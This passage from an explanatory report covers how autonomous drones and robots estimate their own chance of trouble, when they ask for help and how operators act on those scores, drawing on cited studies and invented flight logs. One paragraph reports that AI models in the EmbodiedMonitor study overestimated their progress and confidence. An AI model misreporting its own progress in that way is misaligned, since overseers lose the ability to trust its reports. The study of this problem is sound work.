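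More simulation can reduce this uncertainty with modest computing resources. On a laptop, the 25 flights took about 47 seconds to simulate and less than a thousandth of a second to analyse. At that speed, simulating the 600 problem-free hours needed to support a rate of 0.005 per hour would take about 19 hours. That is practical for a standard route that a company studies in advance, but too slow for an assessment just before take-off. It is even less suitable during the flight, when the result may be out of date before it arrives. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* reports that computing time is proportional to the number of flights and the number of steps in each, so 25 one-hour missions would take about 47 minutes on the same laptop. Running them on several computers at once would shorten the wait.

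Simulation can't reveal a hazard that the model leaves out. Suppose ice forms on 5 percent of a drone's real flights and causes a problem on half of those. The real chance of an icing problem is then 2.5 percent per flight, but a simulator that doesn't model ice will estimate it as zero however many flights it runs. Simulating more flights would lower the statistical upper bound on that chance, making the company more confident in a wrong answer.

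The planner can add to the prediction error. It searches for the route with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose routes whose results the model overestimates. If the same model then scores the chosen route, the same error will make the score too high. A separate simulator, preferably built by a different team, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues recognise this weakness and compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. A low score for model validity gives some protection, because it should cast doubt on the outcome score. But that check covers only features the designers chose to monitor, and before take-off there may be no observations from the new conditions to compare with the model.

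### Turning a score into a problem rate

None of the interval rules takes a self-confidence score as an input. To use a score in one, a company has to find out how often problems occurred on real flights with similar scores. It should first define success as completing the flight without a problem, because a drone that photographs two sites instead of three may fall short of what its operator wanted without needing help. It should then save each score before take-off and keep the ranking, the minimum and the simulator the same, because changing any of them could change what a score means.

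The invented log below covers 1,000 flight hours. The upper bounds are at 95 percent confidence, and each interval is how long the operator can look away with at most a 1 percent chance of a problem during that time.

| Score before take-off | Flight hours | Problems | Problems per hour | Upper bound per hour | Longest interval, using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0079 | 76 min |
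| 0.5 to 0.9 | 300 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 15 min |
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.144 | 4 min |
| All flights | 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 26 min |

The scores let the company leave the drone alone for 76 minutes on most flights and watch it much more closely on the few that need it. Without them, the company would have to use 26 minutes for every flight. The scores would have been useless if problem rates had been about the same in all three bands, however sophisticated the simulation.

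Grouping flights by score also leaves more logged hours in each group. If 600 problem-free hours are divided equally among 60 combinations of wind, payload and route, the upper bound for each combination is 0.3 problems per hour. With three score bands instead, the bound for each band is 0.015. This gain depends on the simulation putting flights with similar risks in the same band. If the simulator ignores ice, an otherwise safe flight with ice will be placed in the safest band and given that band's long unsupervised interval.

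If a company cancels flights with low scores, it could fly some of those missions over empty ground, with an operator watching throughout, to check whether the scores are accurate.

The simulated flights can also give an interval directly. Suppose the software runs 1,000 flights and records when the first problem occurs in each. If the tenth-earliest of these problems occurs after 35 minutes, about 1 percent of the simulated flights have had a problem by then, so an operator with a 1 percent limit could look away for 35 minutes at the start. This method does not assume a constant problem rate, so it can allow for a storm late in the flight, but it needs many more than 25 runs. The company must still compare the forecasts with real flights. If its log contains three times as many problems as the simulation predicted for those flights, it could multiply the predicted rates by three until engineers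 find what the model lacks. That correction might fail on a new route, where the model could be wrong by a different factor.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. If the software always predicts an 80 percent chance of success and eight flights in ten succeed, the Brier score is 0.16. If only half succeed, it rises to 0.34.

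The Brier score is much less useful for rare problems. Suppose that one flight in 100 fails. Software that always predicts a 100 percent chance of success scores 0.01, and software that correctly predicts a 99 percent chance scores 0.0099. The scores are nearly equal, but an operator who believed the first forecast would see no reason ever to check the aircraft. Comparing the predicted and actual number of problems among flights with similar predicted chances of success is a better way to judge forecasts used to set unattended intervals.

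### Other ways to predict trouble

Simulated missions usually omit some kinds of failure. The aircraft study modelled flight dynamics, battery and wind, so its results could not include a broken motor or a lost command link. The 2025 survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* describes methods for estimating component failure rates and link interruptions, and some of these methods also use repeated random simulation. If such faults do not depend on the weather or the route, a company can add their rate to the problem rate from its simulated missions.

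Another approach is to predict trouble seconds or minutes ahead and sound an alarm. Like the alerts in the recovery-window calculation, these alarms can let operators leave the aircraft unsupervised for considerably longer if the company knows what share of problems they miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to limit that share with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples without assuming the data follow a particular distribution.

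Their monitor is for test pilots, who perform risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is unknown. The researchers varied the aircraft's properties at random and simulated flights until they had 50 that became unsafe, meaning sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration due to gravity. The monitor uses the latest measurements to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then compares that prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor should miss no more than a chosen share of unsafe flights. In tests on 500 further simulated flights, the share it missed stayed within that limit.

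The guarantee holds only if the real flight resembles the simulated ones, as if all had been drawn at random from the same set. It limits missed alarms but not false ones, which the researchers measured separately. With 50 unsafe examples, the guaranteed miss rate cannot be lower than about one unsafe flight in 51 unless the alarm sounds all the time. A quarter of a second may help a pilot who is already holding the controls, but not an operator who needs two minutes to take over.

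*SCORE* (2026) applies conformal prediction to drones flying among obstacles in poor visibility. The system measures how far its estimates of the distance to obstacles were off in test scenes, and enlarges the no-go zone around each obstacle to allow for most of those errors. With 99 past errors and a 5 percent limit, for example, it would use the 95th smallest. If that error was 40 centimetres, the drone would treat every obstacle as 40 centimetres closer than it appeared. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are in range, in view and not hidden behind something else, so a wire that the sensors miss has no safety margin.

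Erratic behaviour can also be a warning sign. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) examined about 5,000 simulated flights they had designed to challenge the obstacle avoidance of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone kept changing its planned path and heading before some collisions and near misses. The researchers built a monitor, Superialist, that learns what normal control signals look like and flags those that don't fit. It doesn't need access to the internal workings of the obstacle-avoidance software.

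Superialist detected erratic decisions well, with up to 96 percent of its alarms correct and up to 93 percent of erratic episodes found. It was less good at predicting danger, with at most 74 percent of alarms correct and 87 percent of unsafe states found. Some hesitant drones recovered, and between 11 and 36 percent of unsafe states, depending on the dataset, followed no clear sign of hesitation. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of faults in drones' estimates of their own position and motion, similarly distinguishes anomalies, which may be harmless, from failures. On ordinary flights, where danger is much rarer than in these tests, a larger share of Superialist's alarms would probably be false.

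On average, the first warning came about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. That is long enough for someone already watching to react, or for software to make the drone stop and hover. An operator who is busy with pipeline images and needs two minutes to take over would be too late.

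## Detecting in flight that the estimate is out of date

A forecast made before take-off relies on assumptions about wind, battery, radio link and position, all of which can change within minutes. *MOAR Planner* (2026) describes an inspection-drone route planner that scores the risk from each of these four factors from 0 to 1 throughout the flight. It bases the wind score on wind speed and how close the motors are to their limits, and the battery score on the remaining charge and the distance home. These scores are quick to compute, but they are not probabilities, so an operator can't put them into an interval rule.

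To update the forecast itself, the software has to simulate the rest of the flight again, either on a schedule or when something unexpected happens. A ten-minute schedule wastes computing on a calm flight and reacts about five minutes late, on average, when conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposes reassessing only when there is evidence that confidence should have changed. This is faster and uses less computing if the software detects that evidence, but if it misses a change, the old forecast stays in place. An occasional scheduled reassessment would limit how long an outdated forecast stays in use.

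### Measuring surprise

Conlon and colleagues developed the event-triggered approach in their 2024 work on ground robots. Before the mission, the software simulates the task several times and stores the predicted position at each moment, along with how much it varied between runs. It also gives the operator a first outcome score. During the mission, it compares each new observation with the stored prediction for that moment.

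The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability, according to the prediction, of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. A value near 1 means that the observation was close to what the software expected, and a value near 0 means that it was very surprising. If the prediction follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, the index for an observation x is

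SI = 2 × (1 − Φ(|x − μ|/σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose a drone's predicted position has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The index is 0.80 if the drone is 5 metres off, 0.32 at 20 metres and about 0.05 at 40 metres.

The software calculates an index for each monitored quantity and takes the lowest as its measure of model quality. If the indices are 0.8 and 0.6 for horizontal position and 0.03 for altitude, model quality is 0.03. The average, 0.48, would hide the altitude error.

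When model quality falls below a threshold, δ, the software simulates the rest of the mission from the current position, including any obstacles it has sensed since the start. It then replaces the stored predictions and gives the operator a new outcome score. The designer chooses which quantities to monitor. The ground robot's software monitored only position, so on a drone the same settings would not react to a battery draining too fast until the drone slowed or left its route.

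Even with a perfect model, a threshold of 0.05 means that a single quantity triggers a reassessment by chance in 5 percent of checks, and at least one of three independent quantities does so in 14 percent. Designers can reduce these false triggers by lowering the threshold, waiting for several low readings in a row or making the predictions less precise, but each of these changes delays the response to a real problem. With a standard deviation of 20 metres, a drone must be 39 metres off course to trigger a reassessment at 0.05, and doubling the standard deviation doubles that distance.

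A surprising observation may be a rare event that the model allows for, or a sign that the model is wrong. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) notes that the two are generally difficult to tell apart. The surprise index also can't show whether a change is good or bad, because an unexpected tailwind can be as surprising as a headwind, so the new simulation has to determine that.

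### Results on a ground robot

Conlon and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three conditions, first with a simulated robot and then with a real one. In the first condition, the software had information about a rough patch on the route, and in the second, the patch was unexpected. In the third, an unexpected obstacle blocked the path. The rough patch was an area of slow, erratic movement in the simulation and a set of sandbags in the laboratory.

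| Condition | Mean model quality, simulated robot | Mean model quality, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected disturbance | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected blocked path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ranking was the same for both robots, but the software rated the sandbags as much less surprising than the simulated patch. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the accurate model from the disturbance on average in simulation, but not in the laboratory. A drone company would therefore have to adjust the threshold using real flights.

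The high values for the accurate model suggest that the predictions were very broad. If the predicted spread had matched the robot's actual variation, the average index for one quantity would have been 0.5, and the lowest of three would have averaged less. Broad predictions prevent needless reassessments but make small deviations harder to detect.

In simulation, Conlon and colleagues found that each surprise check took 0.003 seconds on a desktop computer, while a full reassessment with ten simulated runs took about 46 seconds. They tried seven thresholds for triggering a reassessment, from 0 to 1. At 0, the software never reassessed after the start, and at 1 it did so almost constantly. Higher thresholds made the reported confidence more accurate (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but the software spent more of the mission computing (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers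 concluded that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise for their robot.

"Accurate" here meant close to the result of reassessing at every step. The experiment therefore shows that surprise is a useful signal for when to run a new simulation, but it does not show that the new simulation correctly predicts success.

A demonstration with the real robot used a threshold of 0.05. In each of ten runs, someone placed a box in the robot's path and the robot stopped automatically. The stored predictions assumed it was still moving, so its position became more and more surprising until the software reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered the robot around the box and gave back control. After another reassessment, the software reported "very good confidence" and the robot drove on to its goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, and an operator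 who didn't know the system or expect the box might have responded more slowly.

### Reassessing an aircraft that keeps moving

The robot could stand still during the 46-second calculation. A fixed-wing aircraft must maintain a minimum airspeed, as *Safe Periodic Trochoidal Paths for Fixed-Wing UAVs in Confined Windy Environments* (2025) explains. At 25 metres per second, it would fly more than a kilometre before the new score was ready. It could circle, but a wind of 7 metres per second would push a circle flown at a constant bank angle about 320 metres downwind in that time. The paper proposes loiter paths designed to stay safe when the wind changes.

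The calculation also uses part of the recovery window. If a problem becomes irreversible after three minutes and the operator needs two minutes to take over, a 46-second reassessment leaves 14 seconds to detect the problem. The software could instead alert the operator at the first surprise and send the score when it is ready. This saves time but interrupts the operator for surprises that turn out to be harmless.

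Faster simulators can shorten the calculation. *TACO* (2025) describes a simulator that runs many small drones at once and is about 25 times as fast as before on an ordinary processor. A similar gain would cut a 46-second calculation to about two seconds. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) runs 4,096 simulated drones by default on one graphics processor. This fast version leaves out aerodynamic effects, so it would be a poor choice for working out whether a drone can cope with unexpected wind.

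Planning during flight can already be fast enough for some tasks. *PRO-SPECT* (2026) describes software that updates the routes of a drone and a ground vehicle as wind delays the drone. In ten simulated missions, less than 1 percent of mission time was spent waiting for computation. One mission exceeded a time limit, which matched the planned 10 percent risk, but ten missions are too few to rule out a true risk of almost 40 percent.

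Other calculations are still too slow. *PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) calculated new control settings for a simulated drone after a fault, to limit its risk of hitting people or buildings. The calculation took 8 to 54 seconds on average, depending on the fault and the hazard, and almost 400 seconds in the worst case with wind. With the parameters printed in the paper, the simulated flight lasted only a quarter of a second. Control settings calculated after the wind began cut the risk of hitting a person by an average of 53 percent compared with a standard controller, while settings prepared before the flight cut it by 24 percent. Fronda and colleagues suggest using the prepared settings when there is no time to calculate better ones.

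Doing the slow work in advance suits an aircraft that can't stop. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues used a fast program to check 20 times a second whether a drone's surroundings resembled its past experience. If the surroundings were unfamiliar, a slower language model assessed whether the difference was dangerous. Meanwhile, the planner chose only movements that would keep several recovery routes open for the longest time the language model might take to respond.

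In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did more of the work before the alarm. During normal flight, AI models identified possible landing sites and hazards, which took roughly 4 to 16 seconds per request. When an alarm sounded, a drone needed 0.011 seconds to check for hazards and 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

Other monitors, such as the test-pilot alarm by Feldman and colleagues, do nearly all their computing before take-off. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates in advance the conditions under which a surveillance robot can keep its information up to date. During the mission, the monitor only checks whether the latest measurements satisfy those conditions. These methods are fast, but they depend on someone having anticipated the relevant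 conditions.

### Learning when to ask for help

Once the software detects a change, it has to decide whether to call the operator. A simple rule might sound an alert whenever confidence falls below a set value, but some alerts would be for problems the aircraft would overcome alone, and others for problems the operator can't fix.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a program to ask for help only when it is likely to be useful. They used records of 134 simulated missions in which people supervised a robot exploring tunnels and gave it new waypoints when it got stuck. The program uses recent speed, exploration progress, previous alerts and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate the long-term value of asking for help or continuing alone. During training, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much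 an intervention would help.

The training rewarded the program for exploring new ground. The program gained between 6 and 11 points for an alert that led to a useful intervention and lost a point for one that led to no progress. If nobody responded to an alert, the program lost a point when the robot got moving again by itself and gained one when the robot stayed stuck.

The researchers compared the program with three alternatives in 100 simulated runs:

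- A threshold rule asked for help if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds.
- A score rule asked when predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough.
- LinUCB, a standard learning method, chose the option with the best estimated immediate result, without planning further ahead.

With simulated novice operators, the learned program explored 217 square metres on average, compared with 190 for the threshold rule and about 205 for each of the other two. It explored 16.7 square metres per alert, compared with 4.7 for the threshold rule. It also explored the most with simulated experts, at 232 square metres, compared with 199 for the threshold rule and 224 for LinUCB.

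A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have recovered anyway, so the researchers tested whether intervening helped by replaying 40 situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

Jiang and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking its object detections. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions.

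| Average result | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the threshold rule and four with the learned program. Useful alerts fell only from about eight to seven. The robot recovered faster after alerts from the learned program, in 11 seconds instead of 14, but neither this difference nor the differences in how much people trusted the robot were statistically significant.

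An aircraft would need a different reward because a drone that waits too long to ask for help may crash, whereas a stuck ground robot loses exploration time. The software should also report a serious problem that no command can fix, because the operator is still responsible for the drone and may need to warn people nearby. The study did not measure how many serious problems the program failed to report, so its results can't be used to decide how long to leave a drone unattended.

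Some requests could go to another machine. *PICA* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software learned to call a stronger AI model for help. In the last 50 of 200 practice tasks, the software made 20 calls on its own, a fixed limit forced only 4 more, and the success rate was 98 percent. A drone could use the same approach for route planning if the stronger model was on board or the radio link was working.

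### How alarms lengthen the unattended interval

If an alarm catches a share q of problems in time and the operator keeps checking at the same interval, the number caught too late falls by the same share. An operator who wants to check less often can use the rate of problems the alarm misses, λ(1 − q), in the interval rules.

The table applies this to the hard stretches in the earlier worked example, where problems occur at a rate of 0.08 per flight hour. The margin (10 minutes), the tolerance for late discoveries (one in 500 hours), the risk limit (1 percent) and the costs are the same as before. For the least-cost rule, problems caught by the alarm count as costing nothing.

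| Problems the alarm catches in time | Recovery-window rule | Risk-limit rule | Least-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 min | 7.5 min | 15 min |
| 50% | 10.5 min | 15 min | 21 min |
| 90% | 13.3 min | 75 min | 47 min |
| 95% | 20 min | 2.5 h | 67 min |
| 97% | 60 min | 4.2 h | 87 min |

Under the recovery-window rule, an alarm that catches half of all problems adds only about 15 seconds to the interval, while raising the share caught from 95 to 97 percent adds 40 minutes. With an alarm that catches 90 percent of problems, the other rules allow longer intervals because they do not limit the number of late discoveries. A company that needs such a limit should use the shortest interval.

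By the rule of three, an alarm would have to catch about 100 problems in a row to show that it catches at least 97 percent of them. Encountering that many would take around 1,250 hours of hard flying at 0.08 problems per hour, and 20,000 hours at 0.005 per hour. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulated and staged failures, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

The value of q also depends on the operator's takeover time. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes an alarm that detected gradual damage to a drone's control system several seconds before the drone became visibly unstable. The alarm gave no false warnings in normal flight or sharp manoeuvres, but it has not yet been tested on real drones. Software might be able to switch to a safer mode in those few seconds, but q would be close to zero for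 an operator who needs two minutes to take over.

### What false alarms cost

Most alarms about rare problems may be false even when the alarm is good. Suppose a drone averages one problem every 200 hours, and its alarm catches 90 percent of them but gives a false alarm once every 10 hours. About one alarm in 23 would be real. An operator who learns this may respond more slowly.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) measured this effect with 39 student pilots. The pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets and watching for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had unreliable alarms, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The table shows results when the pilots were busy inspecting images.

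| Alarm | Failures detected | Time to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 16 s |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 4.0 s |

Busy pilots did worse with either type of unreliable alarm than with none. Those who had many false alarms looked late, and then spent about 7.5 seconds more checking that the failure was real. When the pilots were less busy, every group detected every failure. The groups were small, but the result is worrying for an operator who relies on alarms because pipeline images take up their attention.

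Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a gauge to monitor with the help of an alarm. False alarms hurt the students' overall performance more than misses did, and made them watch the gauge more even when no alarm was sounding. Students whose alarm often missed failures still caught about 95 percent of the failures it missed because they kept watching the gauge, but an operator who has turned to other work would not catch them.

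Research on drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people tended to ignore warnings when false alarms were possible, but cites other experiments in which compliance was similar across different false-alarm rates. In aviation, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that pilots' trust in a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground depended on false alarms being very rare.

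How sensitive an alarm should be depends on how often problems occur. At the worked example's costs, raising q from 90 to 97 percent saves about $1.14 per flight hour on hard stretches and $0.29 on easy ones. If answering a false alarm costs $1, the same as a check, the more sensitive setting is worthwhile when it adds fewer than about 1.1 false alarms per hour on hard stretches, or 0.3 on easy ones. The company should therefore make the alarm more sensitive on hard stretches. These figures leave out any slowing of operators' responses to later alarms, so the real limits are lower.

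### Problems the aircraft cannot sense

An alarm can't detect, at any threshold, a problem that leaves no trace in the aircraft's data. If the aircraft can't sense 5 percent of its problems, q can't exceed 95 percent. In the example above, this limits the interval under the recovery-window rule to 20 minutes, even if the alarm catches every other problem.

Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot can detect and understand obstacles. In their laboratory, the software identified obstacles from markers placed on them. Without markers, some sensors might not distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, though the robot could drive over only the box.

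A faulty sensor can also make everything appear normal. If a drone's satellite receiver gives a false position, the autopilot will keep that false position on the planned route. The reported position will match the prediction and the surprise index will stay high while the drone drifts off course. Comparing the satellite position with camera images or another independent source could expose the error.

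Using several kinds of monitor can catch more problems than using one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether operating conditions are within the design limits, whether inputs resemble the training data, and whether the machine-learning model is behaving abnormally. The paper applies these to landing by camera. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent of problems together miss only 4 percent if their misses are independent, but a second monitor that misses the same problems as the first adds only false alarms.

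General-purpose AI models aren't yet a dependable substitute for missing sensors. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models that process images and text estimated their own progress on simulated indoor tasks, some of which included failed actions and other disruptions. The models often overestimated their progress, reported too much confidence and failed to detect when earlier progress had been undone.

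A lost radio link can prevent even a perfect alarm from reaching the operator. The aircraft should therefore send a regular signal that everything is working, and the ground station should alert the operator when that signal stops. During routine checks, the operator should also look at evidence the alarm doesn't use. On a pipeline flight, a camera image that shows no pipeline can reveal a navigation error that isn't reflected in the confidence score.

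## How operators respond to the aircraft's estimate of itself

A confidence score lengthens the unattended interval only if the operator acts on it. In the invented flight log used earlier, operators could leave flights with scores above 0.9 unchecked for 76 minutes, but flights with scores below 0.5 for only 4. An operator who checks every 20 minutes regardless of the score checks the high-scoring flights more often than necessary and the low-scoring ones too rarely to be safe.

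### Trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define trust as a psychological state in which someone willingly depends on another party after considering qualities such as its competence. Trust calibration means matching that willingness to what the machine can do. It is separate from the software's calibration, because an operator may disbelieve an accurate forecast.

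Over-reliance, or misuse, means depending on a machine for more than it can do. Under-reliance, or disuse, means failing to use abilities it has, for example by switching off the autopilot too early. The operator who checks every 20 minutes over-relies on some flights and under-relies on others, so their average interval could look sensible.

Israelsen and Ahmed recommend calibrating what people do instead of how much trust they report. They cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it. A drone company can measure behaviour by logging when operators look at each aircraft and comparing the gaps between looks with the intervals the scores allowed. The comparison is most useful for busy periods, because idle operators tend to check early.

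### Experiments with a displayed self-assessment

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes an experiment with 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They supervised the simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. For each delivery, they saw a map and chose whether to authorise or cancel it. Depending on their group, they also saw the outcome score in words, the solver-quality score in words, both or neither. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if a delivery they authorised ended in capture, and lost a little for cancelling.

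The group that saw both scores completed the most deliveries on average and reported slightly more trust than the other groups. The paper's explanation is that the increase in trust was small because the scores gave people realistic expectations of a difficult task. That is plausible, but people may also have paid little attention to the scores when they filled in the trust survey.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, let 155 online participants change a simulated ground robot's level of autonomy while guiding it across a grid to a goal. Each participant could drive the robot by hand, let it drive itself or abandon the task at any time. Debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. The map showed obstacles only near the robot and in places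 it had already explored.

Before some tasks, the software simulated 100 runs and displayed a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The five labels were "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" and "very good". Some participants saw labels based on the simulations, while others saw labels chosen at random. Everyone also did tasks with no label. For some participants, the robot drove poorly, choosing its moves at random about half the time.

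Accurate labels significantly reduced failures compared with no label. They also led participants to abandon more tasks, which probably accounts for some of the avoided failures. Participants did more of the driving themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad", and left more to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". Some still used automatic control after a "very bad" label.

Participants tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. Each person saw labels on only about four tasks, so they had little chance to discover that a label was random. An operator who used a badly calibrated display for months might learn to ignore it, but could lose an aircraft first. A company should therefore compare the scores with the results of real flights before it shows them to operators.

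The labels had little effect on reported trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with accurate labels, but neither rise was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, a large effect, so people seem to have judged the robot mainly by the driving they saw. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a companion paper, reports increased trust in its abstract, but this is not independent confirmation, because the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same study.

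The payment rules also limit what a drone company can learn from the experiment. Participants started each task with 5 points, and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for abandoning the task and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Abandoning a task was therefore better than leaving the robot to drive only if the chance of failure was above 60 percent. But if a crash costs 100 times as much as a cancelled flight, the operator should cancel when the chance of a crash is above 1 percent. A label that leads to good decisions in the game could therefore lead operators to continue real flights that are far too risky.

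Neither experiment used an aircraft or a real vehicle. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* also cites the 2024 ground-robot paper as a human study with similar findings, but Conlon and colleagues describe that paper's test with a supervisor as a small demonstration. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a real ground robot that updated its self-assessment while they did other tasks. That is closer to a drone operator's job, but the researchers have not yet posted results on the project's page. The 2025 aircraft study by Conlon and colleagues evaluated the score and the computation it required, but did not test how operators used the score.

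*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports on 16 search-and-rescue missions with real ground robots. After watching the robots work without human help, operators said they trusted the robots more and were less likely to intervene in future missions. That change is appropriate if the missions they watched were as hard as the next ones. A drone operator who has seen 50 flights in calm weather may rely on the aircraft too much in the first storm.

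Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people track a target while supervising a mobile robot with an arm that collected objects. The robot could collect an object alone or ask for help, and the person could interrupt it. According to a model fitted to the data, people were more likely to interrupt when their trust and engagement were low and the object was hard to collect. They then used the model to decide when the robot should ask for help, which worked better than a baseline policy for most participants.

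### When novices and experts step in

Operators also judge a vehicle by watching it, and experience changes how they judge it. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Each tunnel included a point where the robot would get stuck or make a poor choice. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They then simulated the robot's response to each person's waypoint and compared the area it explored with the area it would have explored if left alone.

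| | Novice | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they stepped in | Earliest | Closer to the failure point | Closer to the failure point |
| Typical cues | Robot stops, nears a wall or revisits an area | Robot stays stuck after time to recover | Inefficient route or failure after time to recover |
| Area explored, compared with no intervention | No significant difference | Larger | Larger |
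| Average confidence in their interventions (out of 10) | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Experienced operators often gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. One intermediate participant also waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced operators tended to point the robot away from the obstacle, while novices and intermediates often directed it into a detour. In one tunnel, they sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

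On average across the tunnels, the robot did better with intervention from intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone, but not with intervention from novices. In the third tunnel, it did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty there until near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and the others used their single intervention on something less important.

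These comparisons are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Only five of the operators were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four. The confidence ratings come from only 19 of the 27 participants. Still, the novices had high confidence and poor results, which suggests that an operator's confidence is not good evidence that they understand the aircraft.

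Waiting for a vehicle to recover is riskier with an aircraft, because the wait uses up the recovery window. If the window is three minutes and taking over requires two, an operator can wait 20 seconds but not 90. Operators therefore need to learn which difficulties the aircraft usually overcomes and how much time each one leaves them to act. A company that logs early interventions should also record the operator's experience, because a novice may have stepped in before the aircraft had time to recover.

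### Long quiet watches

An operator who uses a good estimate to leave an aircraft alone for longer will see fewer problems, and may find it harder to stay alert for them. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) defines vigilance as the ability to focus on a source for a long time while staying alert to a particular signal, and complacency as a low level of suspicion. Researchers have traditionally attributed boredom to monotonous tasks that need constant attention, and more recently also to having too little to do, as when someone passively monitors an autonomous system. The survey cites evidence that staying vigilant takes considerable mental effort, so watching a map where little changes can be tiring as well as boring.

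Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The task required input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time, and they became less able to keep their attention on the task, but their reaction times to events generated by the system generally got shorter.

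The best performer was attentive most of the time. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 percent lower, because he returned to the task periodically and gave the automation just enough help. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

This result supports planned checks over watching continuously for hours. It doesn't show that any pattern of distraction is safe, because the researchers identified the successful strategy afterwards from a few individuals. A drone's worst problem may also need a response within minutes and occur without a request for input. Cummings and colleagues left open how often people should switch their attention and for how long. The interval rules can determine how often, and a timer can remind an operator absorbed in pipeline images to check the aircraft.

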